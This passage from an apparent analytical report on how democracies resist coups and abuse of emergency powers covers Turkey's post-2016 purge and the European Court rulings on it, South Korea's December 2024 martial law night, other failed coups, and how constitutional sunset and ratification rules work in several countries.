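Counting from the coup, review took about 50 times as long as dismissal. The ratio was about 15 for the civil servants dismissed on August 17, who waited 492 days for review after a selection that seemed to take 33. If the state began choosing people in 2013 or 2014, it spent longer preparing the dismissals than people then waited for the first reviews. The reviewers were slow, but they were behind mostly because they started after the government had finished.

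These figures also understate how long review took, because they cover only the first decisions. If the inquiry commission worked at a steady pace, it did not finish half its cases until around June 2019, almost three years after the August list. Applicants it rejected still had to go through the Turkish courts.

### The wait for Strasbourg

Even people with access to a Turkish court could wait years for a proper review. In *Pişkin v. Turkey* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkish courts had not adequately reviewed the dismissal of a public institute's employee under an emergency decree. The ruling came four years and five months after the coup attempt.

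The court's best-known ruling on the purge, *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), concerned a criminal conviction. The Grand Chamber, which hears the court's most important cases, held that Turkish judges had wrongly treated ByLock use as almost automatic proof of membership in a terrorist organization. The ruling undermined the criterion worth the most points in the FETÖ-Meter, ByLock use, seven years after the navy began using the system.

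On May 5, 2026, the Grand Chamber ruled in *Yasak v. Türkiye* that another man's 2018 conviction for membership violated the ban on punishment without law. The 11-to-6 ruling reversed a smaller panel's 2024 judgment, according to *Grand Chamber Finds Violation of Article 7 in Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026) by the ECBA, an association of European criminal lawyers. In *Broadening the Yalçınkaya Precedent*, Yeşil (2026) interprets the ruling as an extension of the 2023 judgment.

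A ruling for one applicant does not free or reinstate the others. Ali Yıldız, quoted by the civil liberties group Statewatch, said the Yalçınkaya judgment applied directly to 8,000 pending cases and potentially to 100,000 more. The European Court of Human Rights (2026) reports that its judgments on Türkiye in 2025 covered 3,563 applications. At that rate, 100,000 applications would take about 28 years, although the court can decide many similar cases together, as it has been doing.

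Turkey has also been slow to act on rulings against it. In December 2026 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance, again called on it to fix the flaws in these convictions. Stockholm Center for Freedom, an advocacy group critical of the government, reported in *Council of Europe presses Turkey to remedy rights violations in post-coup convictions* (2026) that Turkish government figures showed only 24 of 1,499 reopened cases had ended in final acquittals. Most of these people are still waiting for a remedy more than ten years after the coup.

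### Germany in 1933 and South Korea in 2024

German police began arresting Communists on the night of the Reichstag fire, before Hindenburg had signed the fire decree. They could act this quickly partly because the political police had kept files on Communists for years and already had lists of names, some compiled under earlier governments. A government seizing power can therefore use files it inherited from governments that had no such plans.

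In South Korea, the alleged list was much shorter. Hong Jang-won, then a deputy head of the intelligence service, testified that on the night President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, the chief of military counterintelligence read him the names of more than a dozen people to track down. The names included the speaker of parliament and the leaders of both main parties. Yoon denied ordering their arrest, and troops detained none of them.

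Someone could write down a dozen famous names in a few minutes, so the Korean list would be poor evidence of long preparation even if Hong's testimony were entirely correct. But a short list can be enough to stop a parliament from acting. Turkey's purge needed a large database because its targets were mostly unknown to the public and worked in every part of the state.

### Warning signs

The most visible sign is a law that lets a government remove officials in bulk. Turkey passed one in 2014, two years before the coup. In January 2025 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that 42 judges and prosecutors removed under that law had been denied a fair hearing, according to JURIST's *Europe rights court faults Türkiye for denying judges access to legal recourse* (2025). An assessor could reasonably time the takeover of Turkey's judiciary from the passage of that law.

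The power to dismiss people in bulk can also outlast the emergency that justified it. A week after Turkey's state of emergency ended in July 2018, a new law let the government keep dismissing civil servants without disciplinary proceedings for three more years.

Another sign is that officials name a disloyal group without defining who belongs to it. Turkey's National Security Council began to describe "parallel structures" as a threat in October 2014. Many people understood this to mean the Gülen movement, but a teacher with a Bank Asya account could not tell from the label whether she was considered part of it. A wave of unexplained transfers among judges or officers can mean that someone is already sorting them by loyalty.

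Databases are harder to detect. The FETÖ-Meter's criteria became public only in May 2018, 20 months after the unit began work. An assessor can still find out whether security agencies may collect officials' bank, phone and family records without a court order, and whether anyone independent checks how the agencies use those records.

Many governments vet soldiers and senior officials for good reasons, so a file on an official's contacts is not proof of a planned purge. The risk is much greater if officials cannot see the evidence or answer it before they lose their jobs. Assessors should also ask whether a court could suspend a mass dismissal the next day. Turkey's 1983 emergency law did not prohibit judicial review, but eight days after the 2016 coup attempt, the government's first emergency decree took away the courts' power to suspend dismissals.

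## The first hours: parliaments, security forces and crowds

If soldiers can finish a seizure of power overnight, a court that can suspend a decree the next morning will be too late. On the first day, a parliament is often the most useful institution because its members can decide by a single vote without waiting for anyone to bring a case. The vote can stop a seizure only if enough members are able to meet and the law obliges the leader to obey the result. It also helps a great deal if the soldiers and police sent to prevent the vote refuse or stall.

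South Korea's parliament, the National Assembly, only just had all of this on the night of December 3, 2024. Criminal trials, an impeachment case and a transcript of helicopter radio traffic document that night almost minute by minute.

### South Korea, December 3–4, 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol had been planning martial law since March 2024, according to GIGA (2025), a German research institute. Defense Minister Kim Yong-hyun drafted the declaration and the decrees in late November, according to The Korea Times' *How Yoon Suk Yeol's martial law unfolded*, which draws on the indictment. Early in the evening of December 3, Yoon and Kim gave two police chiefs written orders to blockade the Assembly. Yoon then waited for the 11 ministers needed for a cabinet quorum, announced his decision and left to go on television.

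Accounts put the declaration at 10:23, 10:27 or 10:30 p.m. The table uses 10:27 as its starting point, and most of its other times come from The Korea Times' *Timeline*.

| Time | Hours elapsed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:27 p.m. | 0:00 | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| About 11:00 | 0:30 | Police restrict entry to the Assembly |
| 11:28 | 1:01 | The army announces a ban on political activity and controls on the media |
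| 11:48 | 1:21 | Soldiers try to force their way into the Assembly |
| 12:24 a.m. | 1:57 | Soldiers break a window and enter the main building |
| 1:02 | 2:35 | The Assembly votes 190–0 to end martial law |
| 1:14 | 2:47 | A helicopter lands with more special forces |
| 4:27 | 6:00 | Yoon accepts the vote and lifts martial law |

The motion needed 151 of the Assembly's 300 members. Lee Jae-myung, then the opposition leader and now the president, livestreamed his journey to parliament, asked citizens to come to help, and climbed a fence to get in. The speaker, Woo Won-shik, 67, also climbed in. *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* (Rising and Kim, 2024) reports that more than 150 members had reached parliament by around midnight, but many struggled to get to the chamber. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* counts only 60 inside the building by then.

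The Constitutional Court later found that Yoon had told the army's special forces to break down the door and pull out the people inside because the members did not yet have a quorum. The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling* gives the finding in translation. Members' aides piled furniture in the corridors to slow the soldiers down. The members introduced their motion at about 1:00 a.m. and passed it two minutes later.

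Most of the troops withdrew over the hour after the vote. *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops* (Park, 2026) interviews a guard who had dragged two soldiers to the floor. He recalled that after the vote, soldiers politely explained that they had no confirmation of it and had to wait for orders.

But Yoon had not given up. From 1:16 a.m. he met Kim and the army chief for about half an hour, and at 2:13 Kim asked the special forces commander whether troops could be redeployed, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yonghyun Asked, "Can Troops Be Redeployed?"*. According to Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*, a military official testified that he had heard Yoon say on the phone that troops should keep trying to get in even if the motion passed. The official also testified that Yoon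 said he could declare martial law two or three more times. Yoon denies that he ordered troops to remove or arrest members.

The Assembly took 2 hours and 35 minutes to decide, but its response time was six hours because the president did not comply until then. Yoon still commanded the army for almost three and a half hours after the vote, and during that time his minister asked about using it again.

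### Why the vote came in time

Under South Korea's constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly requests it, so the vote by 190 members bound Yoon to lift it. The vote also gave officers a lawful reason to stop. Lee Jin-woo, who headed the Capital Defense Command, told lawmakers that he withdrew his troops after the vote and before Yoon announced the end of martial law, though he had an obvious interest in saying so (The Korea Times, 2024). In September 2026 a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison and four other commanders to between nine and 18 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026).

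The rule would have been useless if soldiers had cleared the chamber first. Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, gives much of the credit for preventing this to Colonel Kim Moon-sang, whose approval the soldiers' helicopters needed to enter Seoul's airspace. He refused three times because the crews would not clearly explain their mission, which Won says delayed them by 40 minutes. The radio transcript supports a shorter delay. Kang and Kim (2026), in *On the day martial law was declared*, report that the helicopters had to hold for 12 minutes, from 10:59 to 11:11 p.m. The Asia Business Daily carried another explanation, that the aviation unit had neglected its preparations because it was snowing and it expected the deployment to be cancelled. All three accounts may be partly right, but only the refusals would count as defection.

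The length of the delay matters because soldiers got into the building just 38 minutes before the vote. If they had broken in 40 minutes earlier, they would have been inside before midnight, when perhaps 60 members were there. Even a 12-minute delay may have kept more special forces away until after the vote, because the helicopters went back for them and they landed 12 minutes after it.

The best-known act of defection has led to a criminal case. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun told troops not to cross the Seogang Bridge to the island where the Assembly stands. Won describes this as resistance to an unlawful order. The defense ministry later honored 15 service members for refusing or delaying such orders, according to Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025). But in August 2026 a special prosecutor indicted Cho for helping to blockade the Assembly. The prosecutor says Cho had sent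 troops there with batons and did not immediately withdraw them after being ordered to remove members. Cho's lawyers say he thought the operation was an unannounced drill and deliberately held troops back to avoid a clash. An earlier special prosecutor had accepted that Cho's response was passive or amounted to refusal, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*.

Whatever Cho intended, only about 40 of the Capital Defense Command's 200 troops entered the grounds, and none got into the main building. His motive matters for predicting the next case, since an officer who hesitates out of confusion may obey clearer orders. Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, the legal director of the army's 1st Corps, defected in a more dependable way. She advised that the declaration was unconstitutional, and the corps sent no troops, although other units did.

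The soldiers' reluctance is hard to separate from the effect of the crowd. Citizens blocked military vehicles with their bodies and helped members get into the grounds. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* argues that without these citizens, troops might have arrested members before the vote. The Constitutional Court credited both the citizens' resistance and the passivity of soldiers and police. The guard Park interviewed was sure the soldiers were highly trained and holding back. But Lee Jin-woo's subordinates told him they could not carry out his order because it was hard enough just to get in.

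The motion to end martial law would have passed that night without any votes from Yoon's People Power Party. Only 18 of the party's 108 members voted for it, while about 50 waited at party headquarters after the floor leader, Choo Kyung-ho, moved a meeting there, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kukhim, Including Choo Kyung-ho and 91 Others, Abstain from Vote*. Without those 18, the motion would still have had 172 votes, 21 more than it needed. Prosecutors accused Choo of obstructing the vote, but The Korea Times' *Daegu mayor acquitted of obstructing martial law vote* (2026) reported that a court acquitted him in November 2026. The court pointed out that the motion could pass without his party, according to Choi (2026) on the Korean news site inews24.

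The opposition's victory in the April 2024 parliamentary election was more important. If Yoon's party had held a majority of 151 seats, the same rule would not have protected the country unless some of its members had voted against him.

Impeaching Yoon required votes from his own party, and getting them took 11 days. The motion needed 200 votes, and the opposition parties and independents had 192 seats. On December 7, all but three of his party's lawmakers stayed away and the motion failed. On December 14 it passed with 204 votes, at least 12 of them from Yoon's party. The prime minister took over his powers until the Constitutional Court could rule, and the court removed Yoon the following April.

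According to GIGA, a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded. The narrow margins that night make this plausible, and they are a reason not to assume that South Korea could respond within six hours again.

### How long other attempts lasted

| Attempt | Duration | Deciding act |
|---|---|---|
| Peru, 2022 | About 2 hours | Congress removes the president, and the army and police refuse to support him |
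| South Korea, 2024 | 6 hours | The Assembly votes to end martial law |
| Spain, 1981 | About 18 hours | The king orders the army to uphold the constitution |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | About 3 days | Commanders do not storm the Russian parliament, and the army withdraws |
| Germany, 1920 | About 4 days | Workers strike and officials refuse to serve the new government |

On December 7, 2022, President Pedro Castillo of Peru announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and would rule by decree. Congress was due to vote on removing him that afternoon. The armed forces and police said they would not support him, Congress brought its vote forward, and he was out of office about two hours after his speech. Congress could act so quickly partly because it had already scheduled a sitting and had a removal motion ready, whereas South Korea's Assembly had to start its impeachment process from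 the beginning.

On February 23, 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 members of the Civil Guard, a militarized police force, burst into Spain's parliament during a vote on a new prime minister. They held the cabinet and enough deputies for a quorum at gunpoint overnight. King Juan Carlos telephoned regional commanders to keep them loyal. Almost seven hours after the break-in, he appeared on television in uniform and said he had ordered the military to defend the constitutional order. Tejero surrendered around noon the next day.

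Soviet plotters announced on the morning of August 19, 1991, that they had taken over from Gorbachev. The chairman of the Soviet parliament called a session for August 26, which would have been too late to affect the outcome. Resistance came instead from Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, who denounced the takeover from on top of a tank. Tens of thousands of people gathered around the Russian parliament building, and special forces did not carry out a planned assault on it. The army began to leave Moscow on August 21.

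Defection can also help a seizure, as it did in Germany's Kapp Putsch. On March 13, 1920, a naval brigade marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, as chancellor. Most army commanders would not fire on fellow soldiers, so the elected government fled the city. A general strike then shut down transport, power and water, and many senior civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders. He gave up on March 17, and parliament met in Stuttgart the next day.

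Parliament's vote decided the outcome in both self-coups, while the outcome of the three coups depended on whether soldiers and officials obeyed. The table covers only these five failed attempts and no successful seizures, so it cannot show how often these checks work.

### The US Congress on January 6, 2021

Supporters of President Donald Trump broke into the US Capitol shortly after 2 p.m. on January 6, 2021, while Congress was counting the electoral votes that confirmed Joe Biden's victory. Police and the National Guard cleared the building. The Senate resumed at about 8 p.m., and Congress finished the count before dawn.

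In *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022) argue that the attack on the US Capitol was a failed self-coup. Their definition requires the leader to use or threaten coercion against another branch of government. They point out that Trump had pressed state officials and his vice president to overturn the result, called supporters to Washington for that day and told them to march to the Capitol. He then refused requests to call them off. They reject the terms "insurrection" and "rebellion", which they reserve for attacks started by people outside the government, because they think the president instigated this one.

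One objection is that Trump never ordered anyone to storm the building and, in the same speech, asked the crowd to protest "peacefully and patriotically". Pion-Berlin and colleagues write that he could have anticipated violence, which is a weaker claim than that he planned it. A second objection is that the attackers were civilians and the armed forces did nothing to help them. A third is that delaying the count would not have extended Trump's term, which ended on January 20 under the constitution. This is the weakest objection, because bad planning doesn't stop something from being an attempt. The Cline Center first classified the attack as an attempted coup by dissidents and later as an attempted self-coup.

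The label also changes the measured response time. If the event was a riot, Congress recovered in about six hours. If it was the last stage of an effort to overturn the election, the response time should be measured from the first illegal act of that effort, which may have been weeks earlier.

Pion-Berlin and colleagues also conclude that military support separates successful self-coups from failed ones, but their evidence for a general rule is weak. They base it on only nine attempts in democracies, one of which fits poorly. In El Salvador in 2020, President Nayib Bukele entered the legislature with armed soldiers but withdrew his threats a few days later, when the Supreme Court ruled against him. Their list also differs from Chin and Wright's. They count only two successes in seven attempts in presidential democracies, whereas Chin and Wright found that more than four in five self-coups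 by elected leaders succeeded.

### Parliaments shut out of the building

In Peru in 1992, Fujimori locked the members of Congress out. There were enough of them to use their legal power to replace him, but the army ignored their vote. Most Peruvians approved of closing Congress, so no crowd came to defend it.

Tunisia's deputies avoided their locked building in March 2022 by voting online. The 2014 constitution required parliament to remain in continuous session during an emergency and barred the president from dissolving it, but Saied dissolved it anyway, and the security forces continued to obey him rather than parliament.

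### What to check in advance

Letting members attend remotely is still useful, especially on the first night, when soldiers may not yet have decided whom to obey. In Seoul, police stopped the opposition member Lee Jun-seok at the gate, and he missed the vote. An assessor should check whether members who join online count as present, and whether they could still vote if the government cut off the internet. If the rules are unclear, the leader can declare the vote invalid.

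Parliament's response also depends on who can summon it and how many members it needs to act. The Soviet chairman made his parliament irrelevant by his choice of date for its session. France avoids this risk by having parliament meet automatically when the president takes emergency powers under Article 16. Germany has a 48-member committee that can act for parliament if the country is under attack and the full chamber cannot meet. A small committee can gather quickly, but a leader also needs fewer arrests or allies to control it.

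A proposed amendment to South Korea's constitution would have ended martial law automatically unless the Assembly approved it within 48 hours, so preventing members from meeting would no longer have kept it in force. The amendment failed in May 2026 after Yoon's former party boycotted the vote, according to The Standard's *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*. President Lee was still promising a constitutional revision in December, as The Korea Times' *Lee vows sweeping social reforms, eradication of injustices on martial law anniv* (2026) reported.

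Control of the parliament building depends on who commands the police at its gates. In South Korea in 2024, the police followed the national police chief and were restricting entry within half an hour of the martial law declaration. A law of July 2025 now bars troops and police from entering the National Assembly without the speaker's approval, according to International IDEA's *Republic of Korea* (2025). An officer with only minutes to decide can now cite a clear rule, although the law cannot physically stop soldiers. Parliament should also have a second place to meet, as Germany's did in 1920.

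Finally, parliament must be able to tell people its decisions. South Korea's army announced controls on the media but did not enforce them immediately, so Lee's livestream and the live news coverage continued. In Spain, soldiers occupied the state broadcaster for part of the evening, and the king could speak to the country only after they had left. The soldiers inside South Korea's Assembly were still waiting for someone to confirm a vote held in the same building, so the speaker also needs a direct way to notify military commanders.

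## Emergency powers that expire or need a vote

South Korea's parliament ended martial law in 2024 because enough members reached the chamber within three hours. Many constitutions also set deadlines so that parliament can vote on emergency measures even if it cannot assemble on the first night. A ratification window is the period in which a legislature must approve an emergency measure, or the measure lapses. A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it.

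About 90% of constitutions have rules for emergencies, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024). Drafters must decide who can declare an emergency, how soon the legislature must hear of it, and whether the powers lapse or continue if the legislature does nothing. They can also limit how long the powers last, require a larger majority for each renewal, and stop the leader from dissolving parliament during the emergency.

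By 2017, 81% of constitutions with emergency provisions let the head of state declare an emergency, up from 59% in 1950. Just over half required someone else to approve the declaration. Only 36% set a time limit that couldn't be extended without the legislature's agreement, up from 19% in 1979, and 15% banned dissolving the legislature during an emergency, up from 4%.

### Article 48 and the power to dissolve parliament

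Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president take the measures needed to restore public order, use the army and suspend seven basic rights. The president had to inform the Reichstag without delay, as the text in Consider the Source New York's *The Weimar Republic* shows, and had to revoke the measures if the Reichstag demanded it. But the measures needed no approval and had no expiry date, so they stayed in force if the Reichstag did nothing.

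The president could also call new elections at will, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48*. The constitution allowed him to dissolve parliament only once for the same reason, but he could easily find another.

In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's budget measures, and President Hindenburg issued them as emergency decrees. On July 18 the Reichstag narrowly voted to revoke the decrees. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day and issued a new version of the decrees eight days later. The constitution allowed up to 60 days for an election and another 30 for the new Reichstag to meet, so a dissolution could delay the next vote by up to 90 days. The new Reichstag met 87 days after this dissolution.

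The delay also changed the parliament that would vote next. The Nazis went from 12 seats to 107 in the September election. The Social Democrats, who had voted against the decrees in July, now tolerated Brüning's government because they feared something worse. In September 1932 Hindenburg dissolved another Reichstag, citing the risk that it would revoke a decree.

### The Enabling Act's expiry date

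The Enabling Act of March 1933 was set to expire on April 1, 1937. The Reichstag renewed it on January 30, 1937, for another four years. In January 1939, more than two years before the powers were due to lapse, the Reichstag extended them again, to May 10, 1943. On that day Hitler extended them himself by decree, with no end date, and reserved the right to have the Reichstag confirm the extension later.

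The sunset clause failed because the Reichstag had contained only Hitler's followers since 1933. The four-year term made this failure more likely, because the government banned the Social Democrats 90 days after the act took effect and all remaining rival parties within 112 days. The powers would have had to expire within about three months for a parliament with much opposition left to vote on renewing them. Even then, the parties that had voted for the act in March might have voted for it again.

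### Rules written after abuses

Article 16 of France's 1958 constitution fixed one of Weimar's faults by barring the president from dissolving the National Assembly while he holds emergency powers. Parliament also meets automatically, but it has no vote on whether the powers continue. President Charles de Gaulle invoked Article 16 on April 23, 1961, after four generals seized Algiers. Their putsch collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until September 29, about five months longer. He could argue that continuing violence over Algerian independence justified keeping them, but he alone decided whether it did.

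A 2008 amendment lets the Constitutional Council examine whether the emergency still exists. Sixty deputies or senators, or the head of either chamber, can request this after 30 days, and the council must do it after 60 days even if no one requests it. It publishes an opinion that the president can legally ignore.

In 1975, India required Parliament to approve an emergency proclamation within two months, but required no further votes to keep it in force. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had the president sign a proclamation on the night of June 25 and told her cabinet the next morning. Parliament approved it within the deadline, while many opposition leaders were in jail, and it lasted until March 1977.

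A 1978 amendment requires the cabinet to advise the president in writing before an emergency begins. Both houses must then approve it within one month, by a majority of all members and two-thirds of those voting. They must vote again every six months. The lower house can end the emergency at any time by a simple majority, and a tenth of its members can force a special sitting on the question within 14 days.

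Under these rules, the 1975 emergency would have needed three renewals. Gandhi's party held about two-thirds of the lower house, so it might well have won them all. Requiring a written cabinet decision is probably the more useful change, because the prime minister must then involve colleagues who could object before the arrests begin.

Under South Africa's 1996 constitution, a state of emergency expires after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, which it can do for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of all members, and later ones need 60%. This is a mild form of the "supermajoritarian escalator" that the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004. In his version, the required majority rises to 60%, then 70% and finally 80%, so a smaller and smaller minority can end the emergency.

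A minority could also end an emergency while the danger is real, or demand concessions for its votes. Ackerman in effect answers that a government facing an obvious danger should be able to persuade most of its opponents. In *The Bound Executive* (2020), Ginsburg and Versteeg make the related argument that checks on the executive matter especially when nobody knows the best response and societies can reasonably disagree about how much liberty to give up for protection.

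### The US National Emergencies Act

The US Constitution has no general emergency clause. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can declare an emergency and gain powers set out in other laws. The declaration expires after a year unless the president renews it by publishing a notice. Congress could originally end an emergency by a majority vote in both houses, without the president's signature.

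In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot override the executive with a vote of its own, because anything with the force of law must go to the president for signature or veto. The case was about deportation, but it also undermined Congress's power to end emergencies by such a vote under the National Emergencies Act, so Congress rewrote the act in 1985. Congress now needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to end an emergency over the president's veto.

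President Trump declared an emergency on February 15, 2019, to pay for a border wall. By March 14 both houses had voted to end it, with 59 of the 100 senators in favor. Under the 1976 rule, those votes would have ended the emergency after 27 days. The rule had since changed, so Trump was able to veto the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him. Lührmann and Rooney, political scientists who study emergencies, warned in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy* that the declaration could open the way to democratic decline, although they considered American democracy much more robust than Turkey's.

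The annual expiry does little to make up for this, because the president decides whether to renew the emergency and also benefits from it. Presidents have kept renewing the emergency declared over Iran in November 1979 for more than 45 years.

### The Philippine deadlines in 2017

President Ferdinand Marcos declared martial law in the Philippines in September 1972 and did not lift it until January 1981. Under the constitution adopted in 1987, after his fall, a president who declares martial law must report to Congress within 48 hours, and Congress must convene within 24 hours of the declaration if it is not in session. Martial law lapses after 60 days unless Congress extends it. Congress can also revoke it earlier, and the president cannot veto that decision. Any citizen can challenge the factual basis for the declaration in the Supreme Court, which must rule within 30 days of the filing.

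President Rodrigo Duterte tested these rules on May 23, 2017, when he declared martial law across the southern island of Mindanao. Militants linked to the Islamic State had attacked the city of Marawi that day.

| Date | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| May 23, 2017 | 0 | Duterte declares martial law |
| May 25 | 2 | He reports to Congress |
| June 5 | 13 | Opposition members of Congress sue |
| June 13–15 | 21–23 | The Supreme Court hears the case |
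| July 4 | 42 | The court upholds the declaration |
| July 22 | 60 | Congress extends martial law to December 31 |
| December 13 | 204 | Congress extends it through 2018 |

Everyone met the deadlines. The Supreme Court of the Philippines ruled in *Lagman v. Medialdea* (2017) 29 days after the first petition, which is fast for a constitutional case that needed hearings and evidence from the military. But the court considered only whether Duterte, given what he knew at the time, had probable cause to believe there was a rebellion. The petitioners had argued that his report contained falsehoods, including a claim that the militants had attacked a hospital. Under the court's test, some such errors would not matter if enough of the other evidence was sound.

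Congress was less demanding than the court. The Senate and the House each passed a resolution supporting Duterte but did not meet jointly to examine his reasons. Their leaders argued that the constitution required a joint session only to revoke martial law, according to I-CONnect's *Ignoring Constitutional Checks for Emergency Rule*. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in July. Justice Marvic Leonen disagreed, writing in his *Concurring and Dissenting Opinion* (Leonen, 2017) that a power to revoke logically includes a duty to deliberate about whether to use it.

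When Congress met to extend martial law through 2018, it debated for 3 hours and 35 minutes, according to the petitioners in the Supreme Court of the Philippines' *Lagman v. Pimentel III* (2018). Members had three minutes each for questions. The petitioners pointed out that Duterte had already announced the liberation of Marawi. They also argued that the constitution allowed only one short extension, since the original period was 60 days. The court upheld the extension.

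Elamparo's *The Future of Martial Law and Habeas Corpus Cases* traces three extensions and three Supreme Court cases. Martial law ended on December 31, 2019, after 952 days, almost 16 times the original limit. It was much milder than martial law under Marcos, because under the 1987 constitution martial law does not suspend the constitution or replace Congress and the civilian courts. The deadlines made Congress and the Supreme Court respond quickly but could not ensure that either would be skeptical of the president.

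### How long a leader can go without a vote

To make the rules easier to compare, the table gives the latest day on which the legislature must vote if emergency powers are to continue. It assumes a leader who obeys the rules but delays the vote for as long as they allow.

| Rule | Longest time before a required vote | If nobody votes | Longest time to the next required vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Article 48 | No limit | Powers continue | No limit |
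| Germany, Enabling Act | 4 years | Powers lapse | No limit in the text |
| France, Article 16 | No limit | Powers continue | No limit |
| India, before 1978 | 2 months | Powers lapse | No limit |
| India, since 1978 | 1 month | Powers lapse | 6 months |
| Philippines, since 1987 | 60 days | Powers lapse | Congress decides |
| South Africa | 21 days | Powers lapse | 3 months |
| United States | No limit | President can renew | No limit |

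South Africa's rule sets the earliest deadline for a first vote, at 21 days. That deadline would have fallen well before the Reichstag's last chance to stop Hitler, which came 45 days after his first open move against another institution, while the Philippine limit of 60 days would have fallen after it. Both limits would have been too late in Peru, where Fujimori removed the top judges on day 4 and had already closed the Congress that would have voted.

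Narrow emergency powers that last a long time before they expire or need a vote may be safer than broad powers that last a short time. Hitler's cabinet could rewrite almost any law under the Enabling Act, whereas a Philippine president under martial law cannot legislate.

Whether emergency powers continue or lapse without a vote matters more than small differences in the number of days allowed. Under Article 48 they continued, so Hindenburg gained from keeping the Reichstag from meeting. If the powers lapse, a leader needs parliament to meet and renew them. Closing it would cost him those powers unless he was willing to break the law openly, which would give soldiers and officials a clearer reason to disobey.

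India's rule also applies when the lower house has been dissolved. The upper house must still vote within the month, and the new lower house must approve the emergency within 30 days of its first sitting. Without such a provision, a leader could avoid the vote by dissolving parliament before declaring the emergency.

### Renewal in El Salvador and Hungary

El Salvador has one of the shortest limits on emergency powers anywhere. The Legislative Assembly can suspend constitutional rights for 30 days at a time, and each suspension needs the votes of two-thirds of its members. It first did so on March 27, 2022, after gangs killed more than 80 people. The 57th extension runs from November 27 to December 27, 2026, according to Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026). When that extension ends, the emergency will have lasted four years and nine months.

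Requiring larger majorities to extend an emergency protects a country only while the opposition holds enough seats to block an extension. In El Salvador, President Bukele's party dominates the Assembly. Diario Co Latino's *Asamblea concede prórroga 56 del régimen de excepción* (2026) reported that the 56th extension passed with 57 of 60 votes. That is 95%, so the emergency would have survived even Ackerman's final threshold of 80%.

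The police and army had made more than 93,000 arrests by September 2026, according to La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026). The Assembly could have ended the emergency each month but renewed it every time. Supporters can fairly say that this is how a ratification window should work, since elected members voted each time and the policy was popular. But a vote every 30 days is a weak check if its result is never in doubt, and the next election comes too late to protect people detained without the usual rights.

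Hungary's constitution let the government rule by emergency decree for 15 days unless parliament agreed to more. On March 30, 2020, early in the pandemic, parliament agreed to an extension with no end date, which removed the need for later votes. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* describes this as allowing Viktor Orbán to rule by decree indefinitely, and notes that the law also threatened prison terms of up to five years for certain reporting about Covid-19.

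The powers were indefinite, but Hungary's parliament kept the right to withdraw its consent, and it ended the arrangement in June 2020. However, Orbán's party held two-thirds of the seats, and under the law, powers that would previously have lapsed without a vote continued until parliament acted to end them. Hungary spent most of the next several years under new emergencies, first over the pandemic and then over the war in Ukraine.

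### Emergencies without a declaration

A leader can also avoid the deadline by not declaring an emergency. South Africa's 21-day rule never applied during the pandemic because the government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law instead. A minister could extend the declaration a month at a time without a parliamentary vote, and it lasted more than two years.

By May 10, 2020, 99 governments had declared a state of emergency over Covid-19, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt's *This time is different* (2021). They found that many other governments used executive decrees instead. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees without declaring an emergency, and India imposed a national lockdown by decree without involving parliament. Bjørnskov and Voigt suggest that both governments avoided a declaration because earlier abuses had made states of emergency so unpopular.

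India has not had a national emergency since 1977, but the Israel Democracy Institute argues that the systematic use of presidential orders under Prime Minister Narendra Modi amounted to undeclared rule by decree. An assessor should check which ordinary laws give the government powers similar to emergency powers, and whether those laws also have deadlines.

Serbia's government declared an emergency that parliament had to confirm. Four days earlier, the government had banned gatherings of more than 100 people, and it then argued that parliament could not meet. A confirmation requirement is much weaker if the law does not also explicitly end any emergency that parliament hasn't confirmed.

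### Whether emergencies cause democratic decline

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), gave 59% for the same number of countries and the same years, so the estimate depends on how the researchers did the analysis. Both figures are relative increases. If a democracy had a 4% chance of declining in an ordinary year, a 75% increase would raise that chance to 7%.

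It is harder to tell whether declaring an emergency causes democratic decline. A war or an economic collapse could lead a government to declare an emergency and also damage democracy independently. A leader who already plans to weaken democracy also has more reason to declare an emergency. In El Salvador, Bukele's party had replaced the judges of the constitutional chamber ten months before the emergency began. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge this problem when they compare a state of emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may also make it worse.

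Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, tried to get around this by studying natural disasters, since a leader cannot cause an earthquake to gain power. They used data on up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011 and scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on the extra powers it gives the executive in an emergency, such as suspending rights or dissolving parliament. They compared deaths from disasters, controlling for the number of people affected.

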